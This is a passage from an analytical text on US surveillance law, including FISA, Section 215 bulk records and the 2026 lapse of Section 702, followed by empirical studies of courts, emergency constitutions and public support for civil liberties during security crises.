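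| Section 702, from 2008 | NSA employees | the year's rules for targeting and searching |

Outsiders could not easily challenge any of this. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a suit against Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was collecting their messages or was about to. The Court had anticipated this difficulty forty years earlier in its Keith opinion.

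### The emergency window

If FISA was too slow, Congress could allow more time for emergency wiretaps without removing the judge. The law originally gave the attorney general 24 hours after an emergency tap began to apply to the court. An amendment that Bush signed in December 2001 extended the deadline to 72 hours, and the FISA Amendments Act of 2008 extended it to seven days. If the judge refuses the application, the tap has to stop and the government generally may not use what it heard.

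Stellar Wind had been running for almost three months when Congress extended the window to 72 hours, and very few of the legislators who voted for the change knew about the program. In July 2002 James Baker, the Justice Department lawyer in charge of FISA applications, told a Senate committee that the longer window let the government make full use of emergency taps and respond quickly. Gonzales later gave a serious reply to people who asked why this had not been enough. He pointed out that even in an emergency, the attorney general must be satisfied that the evidence meets FISA's standard before the tap begins, so lawyers have to do much of the work in advance.

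A delay during the Iraq war supports Gonzales's point, though judges did not cause it. In May 2007 insurgents captured three American soldiers south of Baghdad, and intelligence officers wanted to intercept communications that passed through the United States. Supporters of a looser law blamed FISA for the delay. According to the government's own timeline, officials spent more than nine hours of the crucial day discussing whether the case met the conditions for an emergency tap and trying to reach Gonzales, who was travelling. No judge had to approve anything in those hours. A seven-day window would have let lawyers postpone more of the paperwork, but a deputy with the power to approve the tap would probably have saved more time.

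### Telephone records in bulk

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the FISA court to order a business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Such an order might ordinarily cover the telephone records of a suspect and the people he called. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that all of a telephone company's call records were relevant, arguing that they included records of terrorists' calls, which analysts could find only by searching the whole collection. Large companies then sent the NSA their call records every day. The court did not write a full explanation of this reading until August 2013.

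Judges allowed analysts to look up a phone number only on reasonable suspicion that it belonged to someone tied to a terrorist group. In 2009 the government admitted that an automated alert system had been comparing each day's new records with 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. NSA officials had understood the rule to apply only to searches of the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and for several months the NSA had to ask the court before each search.

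In 2006 USA Today described a database of Americans' phone calls, but the government did not confirm it. Senator Ron Wyden knew how officials were interpreting the Patriot Act but could not disclose it. In 2011 he could warn only that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

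Once the programme was public, outsiders could test the claims about its value. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, first said that surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots or events. In October 2013 he agreed under questioning that the telephone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

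In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June, and the bulk programme ended that November. Under the act, phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed court approval to request those linked to a specific number. The FISA court could also appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and officials had to declassify significant opinions as far as possible.

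This restored the check only in part, because a request could still reach a suspect's contacts and their contacts. In 2016 the NSA gathered more than 150 million call records from about 40 targets. The agency ended the programme in 2019 after technical errors had repeatedly sent it records it had no right to have, and Section 215's powers expired in March 2020. Bulk collection had lasted 14 years, more than eleven of them before Snowden's leak. In the model of removal and restoration, 14 years corresponds to a yearly chance of restoration (*b*) of about 0.07, close to the figure for the secret programmes of the Cold War.

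### How Section 702 works

The USA Freedom Act left Section 702, the government's main power to collect foreigners' communications, almost unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under this section the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence write a yearly certification, which sets out how the agencies will choose targets and handle information about Americans, and when they may search what they have collected. The FISA court reviews these procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The government may then order American telephone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad.

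No judge approves the individual targets. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the court has moved from issuing specific permits to issuing one general permit a year, which makes a much larger operation possible. The official estimate was about 89,000 targets in 2013. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the 2025 estimate as 349,823.

Targets also write to Americans, and those messages go into the same databases. Analysts can search, or "query", the databases by name, telephone number or email address, as Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) describes. They may search for an American if they think the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence, and the FBI may also search for evidence of a crime. Neither kind of search requires a warrant.

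### Searches for Americans

FBI agents broke even this rule on a large scale. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters on the left and the right, members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant for most searches for Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). Most Republicans voted for it and most Democrats voted against it, at a time when the president was a Democrat.

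Instead, Congress wrote the FBI's internal rules into law. Agents had to record a reason for each search for information about an American and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, and the Justice Department had to audit the searches. This is an authorization requirement too, but the approver and the applicant work for the same agency. The FBI's published count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024 and then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

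Those counts are incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers discovered an FBI tool that could filter foreign targets' messages by the people they had communicated with. An agent could call up a target's messages, pick an American from the list of participants and read what the two had written to each other. The FBI did not treat these searches as queries, so it recorded no reasons for them, obtained no approval and left them out of its statistics.

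The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. But on 17 March 2026 the FISA court, while approving the programme for another year, objected to similar filters at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The agencies had not treated filtering as a query, so they could read an American's messages without following the stricter rules for queries about Americans. According to press accounts summarized by Nextgov/FCW, the judge held that narrowing results to an American's messages counts as a query about that American, so those rules apply.

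The administration appealed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the New York Times. The law required the government to declassify the opinion by 13 September. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed this deadline, and the opinion was still secret in November. Meanwhile, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's queries were "over 99 percent compliant". Homeland Security News Wire objects in *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that an audit of logged queries cannot find violations in searches that nobody logged.

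### The case for the programme and the case for a warrant

The intelligence agencies argue that Section 702 is among their most valuable sources. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Officials have also credited it with helping to find Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader whom the United States killed in 2022, and to recover part of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, paid to hackers. The Oversight Board, which had been dismissive of the telephone records, found Section 702 valuable in both 2014 and 2023.

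But most critics accept that spying on foreigners is useful. They object to searching the collected communications for information about Americans without a judge's approval, and the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how much those searches contribute. In January, Brennan Center lawyer Goitein (2026) asked Congress to close this "backdoor search loophole" and to narrow the range of companies that must assist and of people the NSA may target.

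KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, telling Congress that it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully. Critics answer that the government did not get a warrant to collect the information either. It did not need one because the target was a foreigner overseas, but that reason does not apply when an agent searches the information for an American in the United States. A federal judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that such searches require a warrant or a recognized exception, but the FISA court has rejected that view, according to Brookings.

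The agencies also say that a warrant rule would slow investigations and stop analysts from acting on hunches. The second objection is harder to answer. Early in an inquiry, an agent may suspect that a foreign spy is cultivating someone but have nothing close to probable cause, and a search might turn up the evidence. A warrant rule would prevent some useful searches of this kind, but it would also forbid the search for 19,000 campaign donors.

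The delay would depend on how the rule was drafted. Judges could not review 350,000 foreign targets one by one, but a rule for Americans would involve far fewer decisions, and it could make exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent, such as hacking victims. Congress could also require approval only when a search finds something and the agent wants to read it. According to an FBI figure in the Oversight Board's 2023 report, agents went on to read messages after fewer than 2 percent of their searches for Americans. At that rate, the 7,413 searches of 2025 would have needed fewer than 150 approvals. The true number would be higher, because the count leaves out searches with filters, and agents who search less often probably choose more promising terms. But even several times 150 approvals would be manageable for a court that already handles hundreds of individual FISA applications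 a year.

### The lapse of June 2026

Under the 2024 law's sunset clause, Section 702 would expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Donald Trump, who had once campaigned for changes to FISA, now wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, and wrote that the military "desperately needs" the power. The United States had been at war with Iran that spring. Even so, about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to defeat the 18-month renewal, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. At the end of April the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with tighter internal rules but no warrant requirement, as KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports. Senators would not accept an unrelated ban on a digital dollar in the same bill, so Congress extended Section 702 for another six weeks.

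By early June the parties were moving towards a compromise. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while he was in line for the job, fearing he would use the information against political opponents. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the House bill, with seven Republicans among those opposed (Knox, *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*, 2026). Michael Mukasey, a former attorney general, and Jamil Jaffer called letting the law expire self-sabotage in *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (Roll Call, 2026). Trump nominated a prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director on 11 June, but Section 702 expired at the end of the next day.

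The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the lapse of the FISA surveillance power to be the first meaningful one since Congress created the power. It came while the conflict with Iran was still unsettled, despite the April ceasefire. A sunset clause can therefore take effect even when a foreign danger is fresh and the president wants the power renewed. The senators who changed sides did so because they had stopped trusting the person who would hold the power, not because they had decided the danger was small. The argument that a foreign rival justifies such powers leaves out this question of trust. Trump also weakened his own case by saying he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to a law on proof of citizenship for voters (Fox News, *Dem senators line up behind FISA renewal despite differing concerns*).

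The lapse also had little practical effect, because collection continued. FISA's transition rules keep existing certifications in force until they expire, so the court's March 2026 approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating. Two companies had privately warned in 2024 that they would, and Senator Mark Warner told The Washington Times (2026) that companies would not hand over data without legal protection. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rules preserve both that protection and the duty to comply, and in 2008 the FISA court enforced an order the government had issued under the expired Protect America Act. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

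California Insider reported that two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had asked the administration to draft an executive order as a fallback, and that Trump said he was considering one. An order that replaced the court's role in collecting from American companies would revive the dispute over Stellar Wind, this time after Congress had openly let the power expire. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that a month later the sense of urgency had faded. In November Clayton, by then the director, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

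### The attempt to use the defence bill

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which gave supporters of Section 702 a reason to hurry. Clayton, Attorney General Todd Blanche and CIA Director John Ratcliffe asked Congress to renew it before the new members arrived in January. They warned that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad in a "heightened threat environment", according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was more candid about the timing. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him as saying he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

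Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal of Section 702 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, reports that Rounds explained that the Senate did not have two weeks to spend on FISA alone. On 12 November, 27 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. A member who wanted a warrant rule could try to amend a separate bill, but the final defence bill gets a single vote, so opposing Section 702 would mean opposing the whole military budget plan.

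Cornyn, a Republican senator, and Adam Klein, a security scholar, argued that waiting was risky because officials might not have time to get new court orders before March. Goitein replied that applying for new certifications keeps the old ones in force until the court rules. If she is right, Congress could renew the law in early 2027 without a gap in collection, and rushing would mainly affect which Congress writes the rules.

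Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. On 2 December the defence bill was in final negotiations, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported on 4 December that existing funding would run out after 11 December. As of 4 December, neither a renewal of Section 702 nor a warrant rule had become law. The House planned to sit until 17 December and the Senate until 18 December.

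### Algorithms in France

France has made a temporary surveillance power permanent. After the terrorist attacks of January 2015, a law passed that July let the intelligence services run algorithms on telecommunications networks to look for patterns of connection that might reveal a terrorist threat. The prime minister authorizes each algorithm after an independent commission gives its opinion. Because the software scans the metadata of people whom nobody suspects, parliament first allowed it only as an experiment until the end of 2018. Parliament extended the deadline to 2020, then to 2021, and made the power permanent in July 2021. In July 2024, another law extended the use of the algorithms to foreign interference and threats to national defence for a trial period of about four years. The sunset clauses made parliament review the power, but each time it voted to keep or enlarge it. A government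 may find it easier to justify a system that is already running, especially when the services that run it hold most of the evidence on whether it works.

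## Statistical studies of courts and emergency rule

Famous cases are a biased sample, so political scientists have tried to measure how often judges defer to the government in a crisis and how often emergency rule does lasting harm. They gather every court case or emergency declaration of a given kind and compare those from crises with the rest.

### War and rights cases in the Supreme Court

Most lawyers believe, largely because of a few rulings such as *Korematsu*, that judges defer to the government in wartime. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) was the first large test of this belief. It covered 3,344 Supreme Court decisions on civil rights and liberties from 1941 to 2001, of which 23 percent came during a war.

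Comparing wartime and peacetime rulings directly would mislead, because the Court's politics changed over those sixty years. In the 1960s, which included part of the Vietnam War, people who claimed a violation of their rights won as many as 80 percent of cases in some years. The researchers therefore used matching, a method that Epstein and colleagues' *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* explains. Software pairs each wartime case with a peacetime case that is similar in other ways likely to affect the outcome, including how liberal the justices were, how the lower court had ruled, whether the case had national importance and when the Court decided it. Any remaining difference in how often claimants won is the estimated effect of war.

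In cases that had nothing to do with the war, a claimant's chance of winning fell by about 10 percentage points, a large drop given that claimants won about half of their cases on average. The drop appeared in free speech cases and in race and sex discrimination cases. The effect was consistent for the Second World War and small for Vietnam. The main threat to this result is that matching can only balance what researchers have recorded. If weaker claims reached the Court in wartime, claimants would lose more often even with the justices' standards unchanged.

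Only 62 cases arose directly from a war, such as disputes over the draft, war protests or the relocation of civilians. The researchers found no detectable difference between those the Court heard during the war and those it heard afterwards, but 62 cases are too few to show that there was none. Even if the cases were split evenly between war and peace, a simple comparison of win rates would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so a 10-point effect could easily go undetected. Justices may also put off the hardest cases until the fighting ends, so the two groups could differ in more than timing. The evidence therefore does not fully support the article's subtitle, *How War Affects Only Non-War Cases*.

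### The president's cases

Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, asked whether war helps the president in particular. They examined each justice's votes in 2,193 Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government, a cabinet member or the president was a party. Their statistical model compares the same justice's votes under the same president before and after the country entered or left a war. To identify the cases a president cared about most, they selected those argued in person by the Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate before the Court, which made up slightly less than 13 percent of the total.

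Howell and Ahmed found that war made no difference when all the government's cases were counted together. In the Solicitor General's cases, justices were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wartime. That result is uncertain, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance 12 to 15 percent of the time if war had no effect, and researchers usually want that risk below 5 percent. The evidence is stronger for cases about the meaning of a statute, where the increase was 14 to 15 points. They found no reliable effect in constitutional cases.

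They also compared votes shortly before and after each war began. The Court chooses its cases months ahead, so the cases on either side of that date should be fairly similar. Justices were 26 to 36 percentage points more likely to side with the government in the three to five months after a war began than in the same period before it. When wars ended, support in statutory cases fell by an estimated 14 to 24 points, although most of those estimates could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against a ratchet in judges' votes. But a wartime ruling remains a precedent after the justices become less deferential, as the 1919 free speech decisions did for a long time.

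The Solicitor General might have argued stronger cases during wars, which would make the justices look more deferential than they were. Howell and Ahmed found that he did not argue more cases in wartime, and that private parties appealed at nearly the same rate in war and peace. Howell and Ahmed also calculated that the statutory result would hold even if a hidden difference between cases quadrupled the odds of a case falling in wartime. The study covers only five wars, which is a harder problem. The researchers tested their result by randomly relabelling individual cases as wartime or peacetime 10,000 times, but wars cover blocks of months or years. Anything else unusual about 1941–45 affected many cases at once, and shuffling single cases cannot correct for that.

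### Why the two studies seem to clash

Epstein and colleagues found an effect of war in ordinary cases but not in war cases. Howell and Ahmed found an effect in the cases that mattered most to presidents, but not in the government's cases as a whole. The two studies sort cases differently, since a wartime dispute over a tax statute may be unrelated to the war and yet the Solicitor General might argue it in person. They also measure different outcomes. Epstein and colleagues counted wins for people who claimed a right, often against a state government, while Howell and Ahmed counted votes for the federal government.

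Many rights cases are constitutional, yet Howell and Ahmed found no wartime effect in constitutional cases. Their null result concerns the additional effect of having the Solicitor General argue the case. Adding up the effects they report gives the following wartime changes, in percentage points, in the chance that a justice sides with the government.

| Type of case | Solicitor General argued it | Someone else argued it |
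|---|---|---|
| Statutory | +11 to +15 | −4 to +1 |
| Constitutional | +2 to +4 | +6 to +10 |

The increase of 6 to 10 points in ordinary constitutional cases is close to Epstein and colleagues' 10 points. The estimate is imprecise and might be due to chance, but it removes most of the apparent conflict.

Other studies have found mixed results. Howell and Ahmed report that Nancy Staudt found the Supreme Court about 4 percentage points more likely to side with the government in tax cases, but only during wars for which Congress had to take steps to prepare the country. Tom Clark found that in non-criminal cases, federal appeals courts were more likely to rule against the government during wartime. The claim that law falls silent in war is therefore too strong. Even if war raised a president's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, the president would still lose many cases.

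The statutory result matters most for legal checks that Congress writes, including authorization requirements like FISA's. If justices read statutes more generously for a wartime president, they can weaken such a requirement by reinterpreting it. However, justices often choose whether to decide a case on statutory or constitutional grounds. Howell and Ahmed point out that justices who intend to rule against a wartime president may prefer constitutional grounds, which could produce the same pattern even if war doesn't change how justices read statutes.

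### Whether judges guard process in wartime

To explain why war seemed to have no effect in war cases, Epstein and colleagues conjectured that justices in these cases stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether the elected branches followed the proper process, especially whether Congress authorized the executive's actions. The law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes had made a similar argument in 2004. If this explanation is right, a president who acts alone should often lose, as Truman did in *Youngstown*, and one who acts with Congress should usually win. Three cases about prisoners the government held after September 2001 help test this prediction.

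American forces took Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, into custody in Afghanistan, and the government held him without charge as an enemy combatant. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the lead opinion, by four justices, found that Congress had authorized such detention when it approved the use of force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. This fits the conjecture, but the same justices then weighed Hamdi's liberty against the burden on the military, which, under the conjecture, they would be expected to avoid. They concluded that the government must tell him why it was holding him and give him a fair chance to contest the reasons before a neutral decision-maker. Two other justices, who thought Congress had not authorized the detention, joined them to make a majority for that result.

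In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the military commissions President Bush had set up by his own order violated the military justice statute and the Geneva Conventions. One of the commissions was to try Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that nothing prevented the president from asking Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush asked, and within four months of the ruling Congress had passed a law that authorized commissions and barred foreigners held as enemy combatants from seeking habeas corpus.

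That law set up the hardest test. The president and Congress now agreed, so the conjecture implied that the government would win. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian-born citizen of Bosnia, had been imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay since January 2002. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court ruled 5–4 that he had a constitutional right to habeas corpus and that Congress had not provided an adequate substitute.

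Hardly any detention case could disprove the conjecture if every ruling that grants a hearing counts as protecting process. This weakens the possible defense that *Boumediene* was still about process because the Court gave prisoners access to a judge and did not order anyone's release. Epstein and colleagues published after *Hamdi*, so only *Hamdan* and *Boumediene* test a prediction made in advance, and one supports the conjecture while the other counts against it. At most, these cases support the view that judges pay close attention to what Congress has authorized and sometimes go further.

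The rulings also came late. Boumediene had been in custody for more than six years when he won, and a trial judge ordered his release five months later. The fear that followed the attacks had partly faded by the time he won, which may have made it easier for five justices to rule against both elected branches.

### How emergency constitutions differ

Judges can only enforce limits that exist in law, and these vary widely between countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of countries now have emergency provisions in their constitutions. It scores 351 past and present constitutions on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means no effective limits on the executive in an emergency.

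Half the index covers how easy it is to declare an emergency, including who may declare one, who must approve it and which dangers justify it. The other half covers what the government gains, such as the power to suspend rights, dissolve parliament, censor the press or take property without compensation. Ghana's 1957 independence constitution scored 0.14. Its 1969 constitution, which let the head of government declare an emergency and suspend basic rights, scored 0.51. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71.

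Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so the rules on paper reveal little about how free a rival government is. This is a problem for anyone who bases the argument from a rival on that rival's published law. Constitutions have come to give more power to one person while adding some checks. Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 to 81 percent, and the share that require someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 percent. By 2017, about 36 percent set a time limit and let only the legislature extend it, up from under 19 percent in 1979.

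The index leaves out ordinary statutes, so it misses most of an American president's emergency powers. It also gives its six parts equal weight, because no accepted theory ranks them, and it cannot measure whether officials obey the text. When Bjørnskov and Voigt grouped constitutions by their features, Hungary's fell among those with strong legislatures. In practice, the governing party used its two-thirds majority in 2020 to pass a coronavirus act that let the government rule by decree.

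These differences in the text seem to affect what happens after an emergency. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measured how quickly countries returned to their earlier protection of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, but recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never recover. In the model of removal and restoration, *b* (the yearly chance that a removed check returns) differs between countries and tends to be lower where the constitution is more permissive. This evidence is correlational, and countries with permissive constitutions may also have weaker courts and parties, which would slow recovery whatever the text allowed.

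### Emergencies and democratic decline

The best-known study of democratic erosion under states of emergency covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Its first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode, or lose some of their democratic features, under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), raised the figure to 75 percent. The number of countries and the period stayed the same, so the increase must come from revisions to the data or the analysis, and the exact number deserves little weight.

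Both figures are relative increases, unlike the percentage points in the court studies. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year (an invented figure), its chance under an emergency would be 6.4 percent by the first estimate and 7 percent by the second. Most democracies under emergency rule would still not erode in a given year.

In a later study, *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found that in established democracies from 1973 to 2018, democracy declined after emergencies declared over human-caused domestic events, but not after those declared over natural disasters. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and suitably designed emergency provisions. Those safeguards may themselves prevent abuse, or they may just be common in countries whose politicians already accept limits.

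Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, think governments probably use natural disasters as a pretext to gain power. They found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They also studied autocracies, where rights suffered badly after disasters, which may partly explain why their results differ from Peltz's.

Researchers can also measure abuse by checking whether governments broke their own emergency rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about one in seven. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocrats.

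The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that both a better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. Some of the difference may be in detection, because courts and journalists in law-abiding countries may be better at exposing breaches. Democratic governments, which had little experience of such a danger, may also have actually broken their own rules more often. Either way, a country that obeyed the law in earlier emergencies may not do so in a new kind of crisis.

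### Leaders who already want more power

Selection is the largest threat to all these results. Leaders choose whether to declare an emergency, and those who want to escape legal limits have more reason to do so. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this in 2019, calling emergencies "a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy" as well as a possible cause of further decline. In Turkey, for example, authorities seized one of the country's largest newspapers in March 2016, before the failed coup that July, after which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency.

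An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose researchers have data on 1,000 years of democratic government across many countries. Democracy erodes in 2 percent of the years under leaders who respect legal limits and in 20 percent of the years under leaders who want more power, whether or not they declare an emergency.

| Type of leader | Emergency years | Of these, with erosion | Other years | Of these, with erosion |
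|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects limits | 200 | 4 | 700 | 14 |
| Wants more power | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 250 | 14 (5.6%) | 750 | 24 (3.2%) |

In this example, erosion is 75 percent more likely in emergency years, as in the 2020 study, even though emergencies do no harm. The whole gap arises because power-seeking leaders declare emergencies more often. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or past conflicts, but they have no direct measure of its leader's intentions.

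Economic crises can also make emergency declarations look more harmful than they are. Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments facing political turmoil were more likely to declare an emergency during an economic crisis. Such a crisis can also weaken a democracy without any declaration. Peltz's contrast between natural disasters and domestic conflict helps separate these causes, because no leader can arrange an earthquake. If emergency powers were always corrupting, they should do damage after earthquakes too, but Peltz found no decline after natural disasters. This suggests that much of the harm after political emergencies comes from the conflict or the leader, although a leader also has less use for the power to ban protests after an earthquake.

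There is still good reason to think emergencies have some real effect, because powers such as censorship make it harder for opponents to reverse their losses. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey reports a clear link between emergencies and faster erosion of democracy. Five cases cannot show how common this is, particularly since most of them are well-known examples of democratic decline. The 75 percent figure is best read as a warning sign, since emergencies could cause anywhere from very little to most of it.

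Studies that count declared emergencies miss secret removals of checks, and court data mostly miss them too. The US government made no public declaration when it began COINTELPRO or Stellar Wind, for example. Any harm from such programmes either goes unrecorded or shows up in years that the researcher classes as normal. If it shows up in normal years, declared emergencies look less damaging by comparison.

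### Foreign rivals in the data

None of these studies isolates the effect of a foreign rival. Both Supreme Court studies compare foreign wars with peace, but they count most of the Cold War as peace. Their results therefore measure the added effect of open war during a rivalry, and provide little evidence about the effect of a long rivalry without fighting. In their larger study, Epstein and colleagues also counted some shorter crises, including the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis, but they grouped these with the Iran hostage crisis and the September 2001 attacks.

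Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* (2024) has separate chapters on natural disasters, terrorism and domestic turmoil, but none on foreign rivals. No study appears to record whether a government justified removing a check by pointing out that its enemy had none. To test the effect of this argument, researchers would need to code the reasons officials gave and compare how long similar checks stayed off when officials used the argument and when they did not.

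Coding emergencies as foreign or domestic would be difficult because leaders often mix the two kinds of threat. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he cited North Korea and its sympathizers, but he was also in a bitter dispute with the opposition-controlled parliament, which voted to end martial law within hours. Researchers could class the emergency as a response to a foreign rival based on Yoon's speech, or as domestic turmoil based on his dispute with parliament.

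## Surveys and experiments on public support for checks

Researchers can't assign emergencies to countries at random, but they can randomly choose which survey respondents read about a foreign rival and then compare the groups' answers. Most such experiments have been about weapons. For civil liberties, the best evidence comes from surveys taken after the September 2001 attacks.

### Threat and trust after September 2001

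For *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) surveyed 1,488 people by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002 to study how willing Americans were to give up civil liberties for safety. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84 percent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, and 71 percent wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization. Even so, 77 percent opposed warrantless searches of suspected terrorists, and 92 percent opposed the government investigating non-violent protesters.

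Support for civil liberties was lower among people who were more afraid or who trusted the government more. In *Negative Liberty*, a book based on these interviews and later ones, Davis scored people by how often they chose a civil liberty over a security measure. After adjusting for age, race, ideology and other traits, he estimated that the most worried people scored about 14 percentage points lower than the least worried. People with the most trust in the federal government scored about 7 points lower than those with the least. People who felt no threat and never trusted the government chose the liberty 67 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 percent for those who felt threatened and always trusted it.

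Davis and Silver also report that fear reduces support for civil liberties less among people who distrust the government. The evidence for this interaction is weaker, because it was not statistically significant in the book's version of the analysis. But trust also mattered on its own, which fits the Senate's refusal in June 2026 to renew Section 702 when many senators distrusted the official who would oversee it. Trust may also help explain why African Americans chose the civil liberty 67 percent of the time and whites 58 percent. Davis suggests that black Americans may have seen a threat from the government as well as from the terrorists, while whites could think mainly about the terrorists.

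Interviewers also tested how firmly people held these views by giving them a reason to reconsider. Among opponents of indefinite detention for noncitizens suspected of terrorist links, 43 percent moved towards detention when told that it might prevent other crimes. Among supporters, 42 percent moved away from it when told that innocent people might be locked up for a long time without charge. Some of this movement was probably noise, since 23 percent of the opponents became more opposed after hearing an argument for detention. Still, arguments for the check worked about as well as those against it. Views on racial profiling were firmer, and 70 percent of its opponents did not move at all.

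### Opinion over the next three years

Interviewers went back to some of the same people in early 2003 and in the second half of 2004. The change in support for restrictions over time after the attacks was mixed. The table gives the percentage who opposed each restriction.

| Restriction | 2001–02 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of telephone calls and email | 65 | 61 | 67 |
| Indefinite detention of noncitizens | 51 | 57 | 61 |
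| Ban on teachers criticizing anti-terrorism policy | 38 | 50 | 53 |
| National identity cards | 46 | 42 | 42 |
| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization | 28 | 25 | 25 |

Support for detention and for silencing teachers fell, but support for the other three restrictions changed little or rose slightly. The 2004 figures are rough because only 349 of the original respondents took part, and they may have differed from those who dropped out. A Cornell University survey of 715 people also suggests that some support lasted. More than three years after the attacks, 47 percent of respondents wanted the government to have more power to monitor the internet, according to Scientific American's *Feeling Terror* (2005).

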